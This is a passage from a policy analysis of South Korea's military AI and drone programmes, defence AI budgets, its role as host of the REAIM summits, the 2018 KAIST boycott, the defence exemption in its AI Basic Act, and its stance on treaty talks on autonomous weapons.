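On 26 June 2026 the ministry announced that it would buy more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones, including short-range reconnaissance drones and small loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive into a target. Jeon (2026), in *S. Korea to field 20,000 drones, train 500,000 'drone warriors'*, reports that the ministry also wants AI-controlled swarms and a long-range loitering munition called K-LUCAS, for strategic strikes and attacks on air defences. The ministry was responding to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, where large numbers of cheap drones have been very effective.

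The "500,000 drone warriors" are service members who will learn to fly drones. Bahk (2026), in *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*, reports that the ministry planned to introduce about 11,000 training drones in 2026 and to have around 60,000 by 2029, roughly one per squad. Under the new plan, the army, navy, air force and marines will each operate their own strike drones, which used to belong mainly to a central command. Many more units could carry out drone strikes, and lower-ranking officers would probably have to decide on them.

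Neither Jeon nor Bahk reports any rule on who decides to fire. When a soldier steers a small munition by video, the soldier presumably decides. Human control is harder to maintain with K-LUCAS, because a drone on a long flight may lose contact with its operator before it reaches the target. It is harder still with swarms, because one person cannot examine and approve targets for dozens of drones attacking at once. In both cases the armed forces would be tempted to let the software choose, and the ministry has given no public indication of when it would allow that.

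The ministry also wants to buy drones faster. An official told reporters that the armed forces should have equipment "fielded first and upgraded continuously based on operational feedback", and the ministry hopes to speed up K-LUCAS by simplifying its requirements. This approach makes sense for batteries and airframes, because drone technology changes within weeks, but much less for software that selects targets, where the feedback could be a strike on the wrong people. Fielding such software first would also fit poorly with the Blueprint's language on rigorous testing.

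### How much money is behind the plans?

The National Assembly set the 2027 defence budget at 72.6 trillion won ($54.7 billion) on 2 December 2026, up 7.3% on the year before. The defence ministry had asked for an 8.2% increase. The Assembly cut the request mainly because a stronger won had made foreign weapons cheaper, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026).

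The ministry does not publish a total for military AI. The nearest figure is for manned-unmanned systems that use AI, robots and drones. The government proposed to raise funding for these systems by 50%, from 800 billion won in 2026 to 1.2 trillion won in 2027, as Choi Ran reported in *2027 Budget Proposal* (2026). The 2027 amount is only about 1.6% of the proposed defence budget and less than half the 3.3 trillion won proposed for producing the KF-21 fighter.

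Other figures cover different categories of spending. The ministry planned to spend 55% more on AI and other new technology (MLex, *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech*), while the drone budget was to rise by almost 20% (Arthur, 2026, *South Korea supercharges defense budget to record levels*). For comparison, the 2025 budget proposal allocated 306.9 billion won to AI-based manned-unmanned combat systems. Spending has clearly grown quickly since then, though perhaps not fourfold, because the newer category may include more programmes.

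These are proposals, and parliament may have changed some of them. The government had asked for 50 billion won to improve surveillance at the border outposts, which suggests the system there is unfinished. In November parliament's defence committee increased the overall defence budget but cut funding for the outposts and suicide drones, according to Park Soo-chan's *KF-21 and Apache budgets rose, so why were border outposts and suicide drones cut?* (2026).

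## Do South Korea's own programmes weaken its standing as a rule-maker?

South Korea's weapons programmes give its officials first-hand knowledge of military AI, but also a reason to prefer weak rules. Supporters of its role in REAIM stress this knowledge, while campaigners are more concerned about the conflict of interest. Few analysts have addressed both. The programmes probably don't disqualify South Korea as a rule-maker, since most of the countries whose behaviour matters also develop such weapons. Its standing suffers more from the gap between what it recommends abroad and what it has made public about its own forces.

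### The case for a host with its own programmes

Woojoo Hong makes the most favourable case for South Korea in the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), calling the country and its four co-hosts "uniquely positioned" to organise the Seoul summit. South Korea makes memory chips that AI depends on, has its own generative AI models and builds weapons that use AI. The Korea Foundation, a public body that promotes the country abroad, funded Hong's research post, so Hong is not a wholly neutral judge.

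It is reasonable to argue that South Korea's own programmes strengthen its standing as a rule-maker. A ministry that has tested military AI systems knows where they fail, and rules on testing are likely to be better if people with that experience help to write them. South Korea also faces a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour, so if it accepted a real limit on its weapons, other armed forces could not easily dismiss the limit as naive. But the Blueprint for Action did not require South Korea to give up any weapon, so it has not yet set such an example.

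Song Tae-eun, a professor at the state-run Korea National Diplomatic Academy, comes closest to discussing the dual role directly. In *Achievements and Challenges of the REAIM High-Level Summit*, Song praises the summit as successful military diplomacy, but adds that as the government uses AI for military purposes, it will also have to attend to crisis management, governance and the credibility of its AI policies abroad.

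Yoo (2026) reports in *AI's battlefield rise from Ukraine to Iran driving South Korean defense overhaul* that officials think AI could become a deterrent comparable to nuclear weapons. According to Yoo, this puts pressure on Seoul both to expand military uses of AI and to seek a leading role in governing it.

South Korea's experience would matter most if it helped persuade other military powers to accept limits. Hong does not claim that it has, and the record is mixed. India and Israel attended the Seoul summit but, like China, did not sign the Blueprint. The organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. South Korea has done better at the United Nations. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), on the South Korean government's website, reports that 171 states supported the latest Dutch–Korean resolution in committee. However, that resolution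 only sets up more discussion.

### The case that developers will keep the rules soft

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), written before the Seoul summit, it objected that REAIM was also an industry event. It argued that the exhibition and the presence of arms companies promoted the concerns of people with "a vested interest" in spreading military AI. It also warned governments not to let such initiatives distract them from negotiating binding law.

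The coalition repeated the criticism at the A Coruña summit. Elizabeth Minor, its head of policy, said that the "unenforceable guidelines" the coalition expected from the meeting were not enough (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Minor also said that protecting civilians must come before the interests of arms developers and "highly militarised states". South Korea is plainly such a state, but Minor did not name it, and the coalition's complaint is about REAIM as a whole.

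In *No reason to delay negotiations*, a statement to the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, the British weapons-law group Article 36 challenged the states going to the Korean-hosted summit to give their criteria for "responsible use". The Blueprint does not really provide these criteria, because it lists good practices but includes no test for telling responsible use from irresponsible use.

The organisers argue in their defence that governments need a common understanding before they can agree on norms. The Dutch government made this case in Netherlands and You's *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024), which describes responsible use of the technology as a race against the clock. South Korea's stated aim as co-host of the first summit was similarly to create political momentum for dialogue between governments, companies, civil society and academics, according to the Government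 of the Netherlands' *Co-hosting the REAIM 2023 Summit*. A voluntary text can also cover decision-support software, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out.

REAIM's texts are unenforceable, but the claim that REAIM distracts from efforts to agree a treaty is weaker. The Netherlands also chaired the CCW expert group and led the drafting of its text on autonomous weapons. The Associated Press reported that when the CCW failed to agree on binding rules in November 2026, activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States. Those governments would presumably have resisted a treaty even if REAIM had not existed.

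South Korea has a growing commercial interest in arms exports. According to SIPRI, it was the world's tenth-largest exporter of major arms in 2020–24, and its share of global exports had risen to 2.2% from 0.9% a decade earlier. In 2024 Hanwha Group, whose aerospace company now includes the maker of the SGR-A1 sentry, earned more from exports than from domestic sales for the first time. The London think tank IISS (2025) reports that President Lee's government wants South Korea to be one of the top four arms exporters by 2030.

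Much of the recent growth in South Korea's arms exports came from European countries replacing equipment they had sent to Ukraine, so autonomous weapons probably account for little of it. Strict rules on autonomy would cost exporters more if the drones and combat robots they are now developing find buyers abroad. The conflict between sales and restrictions has already appeared on a small scale at DODAAM, where an engineer would not rule out selling a gun turret without safeguards.

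South Korea has a motive to weaken the rules to protect its sales, but there is no public evidence that it did so at REAIM. A simpler explanation for the Blueprint's soft wording is that the organisers wanted as many signatures as possible. The next text was more specific, and fewer governments signed it.

### What South Korean groups have said

The South Korean groups PEACEMOMO, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and World Without War might be expected to criticise the Seoul summit, but none seems to have published a prominent statement on it. They have criticised the arms trade and military AI separately.

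In April 2025 all three joined other groups in a statement to presidential candidates that opposed making lethal arms a "growth industry" and profiting from wars abroad (Global Days of Action on Disarmament Campaign, 2025). The groups were criticising export policy and did not connect this to REAIM. PEACEMOMO also held an international seminar in Seoul on AI weapons in November 2024, two months after the summit. The announcement in Asia Business Daily's *'AI Killer Robots' Controlling Ukraine and Gaza Strip... Is This Okay?* focused on the threat to human rights and peace.

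*AI weapons with a lowered threshold for 'human control'* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, lists South Korea with the United States, China, Russia and Israel among the countries developing weapons that need less human involvement. Its example is an exercise that the army announced on 14 October 2026, in which soldiers trained at Yangpyeong with AI, robots and unmanned vehicles. The exercise shows that the army is using more machines, but not that any of them could fire without an order.

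### The KAIST boycott

Foreign researchers once pressured a South Korean university over military AI and got a promise from it within days. In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of the country's leading universities, opened a defence AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The centre planned to work on systems that help commanders make decisions, navigation for large unmanned submarines, aircraft training, and object recognition and tracking.

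In a March letter about the centre, Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked the South Korean government how it would keep meaningful human control over identifying, selecting and attacking targets. The group also urged the government to "swiftly adopt national policy and legislation" to prevent the development of fully autonomous weapons.

In April Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, organised a boycott of KAIST. More than 50 researchers from about 30 countries signed an open letter saying they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it on research until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

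KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, replied that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. He also promised that it would not do research that violated human dignity, including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers then called off the boycott.

KAIST's promise covered its own research but did not bind Hanwha Systems, the defence ministry or the Agency for Defense Development. It did not require KAIST to close the centre or let outsiders inspect it, and it left "meaningful human control" undefined. The university could still work on software that recognises objects, and another organisation could later use similar software in a weapon. South Korea does not appear to have passed the law that Stop Killer Robots asked for.

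Still, the researchers obtained a more specific promise from a university than the REAIM summits have from governments. They had leverage because KAIST depends on foreign collaboration, which they could withhold. The defence ministry is much less vulnerable to that kind of pressure.

### The defence exemption in the AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, companies that provide such systems must manage the risks, ensure human oversight and document their safety measures. These duties resemble what the Blueprint recommends for armed forces.

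Article 4(2) of the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or security, so a system with both civilian and military uses may still fall under the Act. A presidential decree determines which systems qualify for the exemption.

At a committee meeting on 17 December 2024, before the law passed, the opposition lawmaker Kim Yong-min said that leaving the definition to a decree meant "broadly excluding everything". Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that he also asked whether the state could use exempt AI to track lawmakers' locations, as had happened during "the recent insurrection". He meant President Yoon's brief imposition of martial law two weeks earlier. The authorities had since arrested, over his part in it, Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister who had welcomed delegates to the Seoul summit.

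Kim Yong-min suggested treating defence AI as high-impact. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that parliament could pass separate legislation for defence if necessary. South Korean digital rights campaigners also objected to the defence exemption. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the "controversial exemption" among the law's main faults, along with weak penalties and its failure to ban any uses of AI.

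South Korea is not unusual in exempting military systems from its AI Basic Act. The European Union's AI Act does the same, and there are good reasons not to let a civilian ministry inspect secret weapons. The more important question is whether other rules cover military AI. Before the Basic Act took effect, Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim's paper for CSIS, *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, found "no clear legal basis" outside the Act either for using AI in defence or security.

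Bae and Kim were mainly worried that this would make it harder to use AI well and to cooperate with allies. It also makes the armed forces harder to restrain, because without a defence AI law, parliament and the courts have fewer specific duties to enforce. The action plan's deadline for proposing a Defence AI Act came about a year and a half after Yoo said separate legislation could follow.

### Safety standards and published rules

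A working group of about 30 experts is drafting standards for the safety and reliability of AI weapons, according to Digital Watch's *Defence AI Centre at heart of Korean strategy*. It includes members from the Defense Acquisition Program Administration, the arms-buying agency. This is the clearest sign that South Korea is turning the Blueprint's language on testing into standards its engineers could use.

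The standards are part of a strategy to develop AI weapons faster. The government also plans to share large amounts of military data with arms companies, move classified databases into a common defence cloud and create a public–private fund. Writing standards alongside the weapons is reasonable, and better than writing them afterwards. But the purchasing agency also wants to deliver equipment quickly, so it has some reason to prefer standards that are easy to meet.

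Reliability standards, like the safety measures in the action plan, would not determine when a weapon may attack without an order. To do that, they would need to specify who must approve an attack, what that person must know first and how much time they should have to decide.

South Korea has taken a clearer position on human control in its diplomacy. In its 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI, it supported safeguards, human judgement and control over the use of force, and the ability to trace how a system reached its output. It is unclear which of these its own forces must follow. The defence ministry does not seem to have published a general directive on human control, testing or legal review for AI weapons, though it may have an internal one.

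As a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, South Korea must check whether using a new weapon would break international law, regardless of the Blueprint. The ministry could explain how it does this for software that changes after the review, without revealing anything about a particular weapon.

The United Kingdom, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, shows that a military power can publish such rules. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued the directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers systems from development to retirement. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess the ethical risks of their projects. Outsiders can compare what British forces do with what the directive requires, which is much harder to do in South Korea. However, the directive is not a law, and publishing it does not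 prove that the forces obey it.

The comparison also weakens the claim that having weapons programmes is itself the problem. Like South Korea, Britain develops military AI, exports arms and has resisted a new treaty on autonomous weapons. South Korea faces a more immediate threat on its border and may need to keep more about specific systems secret. That would justify withholding details of their sensors and targets, but would hardly justify withholding a general rule on who may order an attack.

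### Votes and the question of a treaty

South Korea has generally supported talks on autonomous weapons but not a binding treaty. In 2018 it joined the United States, Russia, Israel and Australia in opposing the start of treaty negotiations. In 2023 it co-wrote draft articles with the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and Poland. The articles would have prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but such weapons are already unlawful to use. South Korea does not appear to have called for a binding treaty since.

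The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first resolution passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The second, which set up informal consultations in New York, passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, December 2024). South Korea appears to have voted for both.

South Korea was cautious about the second resolution. In Republic of Korea (2024), a paper for the CCW's annual meeting, it said it looked forward to the consultations but wanted them to help the CCW's expert group, which it called "the most appropriate forum". It also cited the explanation of its vote that it had given jointly with other states. In 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)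 does not list South Korea as a co-sponsor.

The choice of forum matters because the General Assembly, unlike the CCW, can act by majority. South Korea's preference for the CCW is defensible because Russia, the United States, India and Israel all take part in it, and a treaty without them would not cover many of the most important weapons. Republic of Korea (2025), another paper for the CCW, also praises the convention's flexibility. But South Korea willingly took military AI to the General Assembly when the subject was voluntary dialogue, and it is more reluctant to take autonomous weapons there, since a majority could start negotiating a treaty.

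South Korea has been active in the CCW talks. At the expert group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten or more times by the last morning, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By then, 76 states had backed negotiations based on the group's text. South Korea's frequent statements show that it takes the talks seriously, but not what it argued for.

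The group weakened its text at that session. An earlier draft required states to be able to predict, trace and explain what an autonomous weapon does, and limited how many attacks it could carry out by itself. Hankyoreh 21 found that both provisions were missing from the final report. Moon A-young, who heads PEACEMOMO and watched the session in Geneva, said their removal would make it harder to find out what went wrong after an accident.

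The magazine quotes three delegations, those of Russia, India and Israel, as questioning the terms "traceable" and "explainable". South Korea had endorsed traceability a year earlier for military AI other than autonomous weapons, and it would be odd for it to want less traceability in a weapon that fires by itself. Defending the requirement in Geneva would give its diplomats a good answer to the suspicion that South Korea prefers soft rules.

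South Korea was not among the seven countries that went further before the CCW's conference in November and proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Those countries were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.
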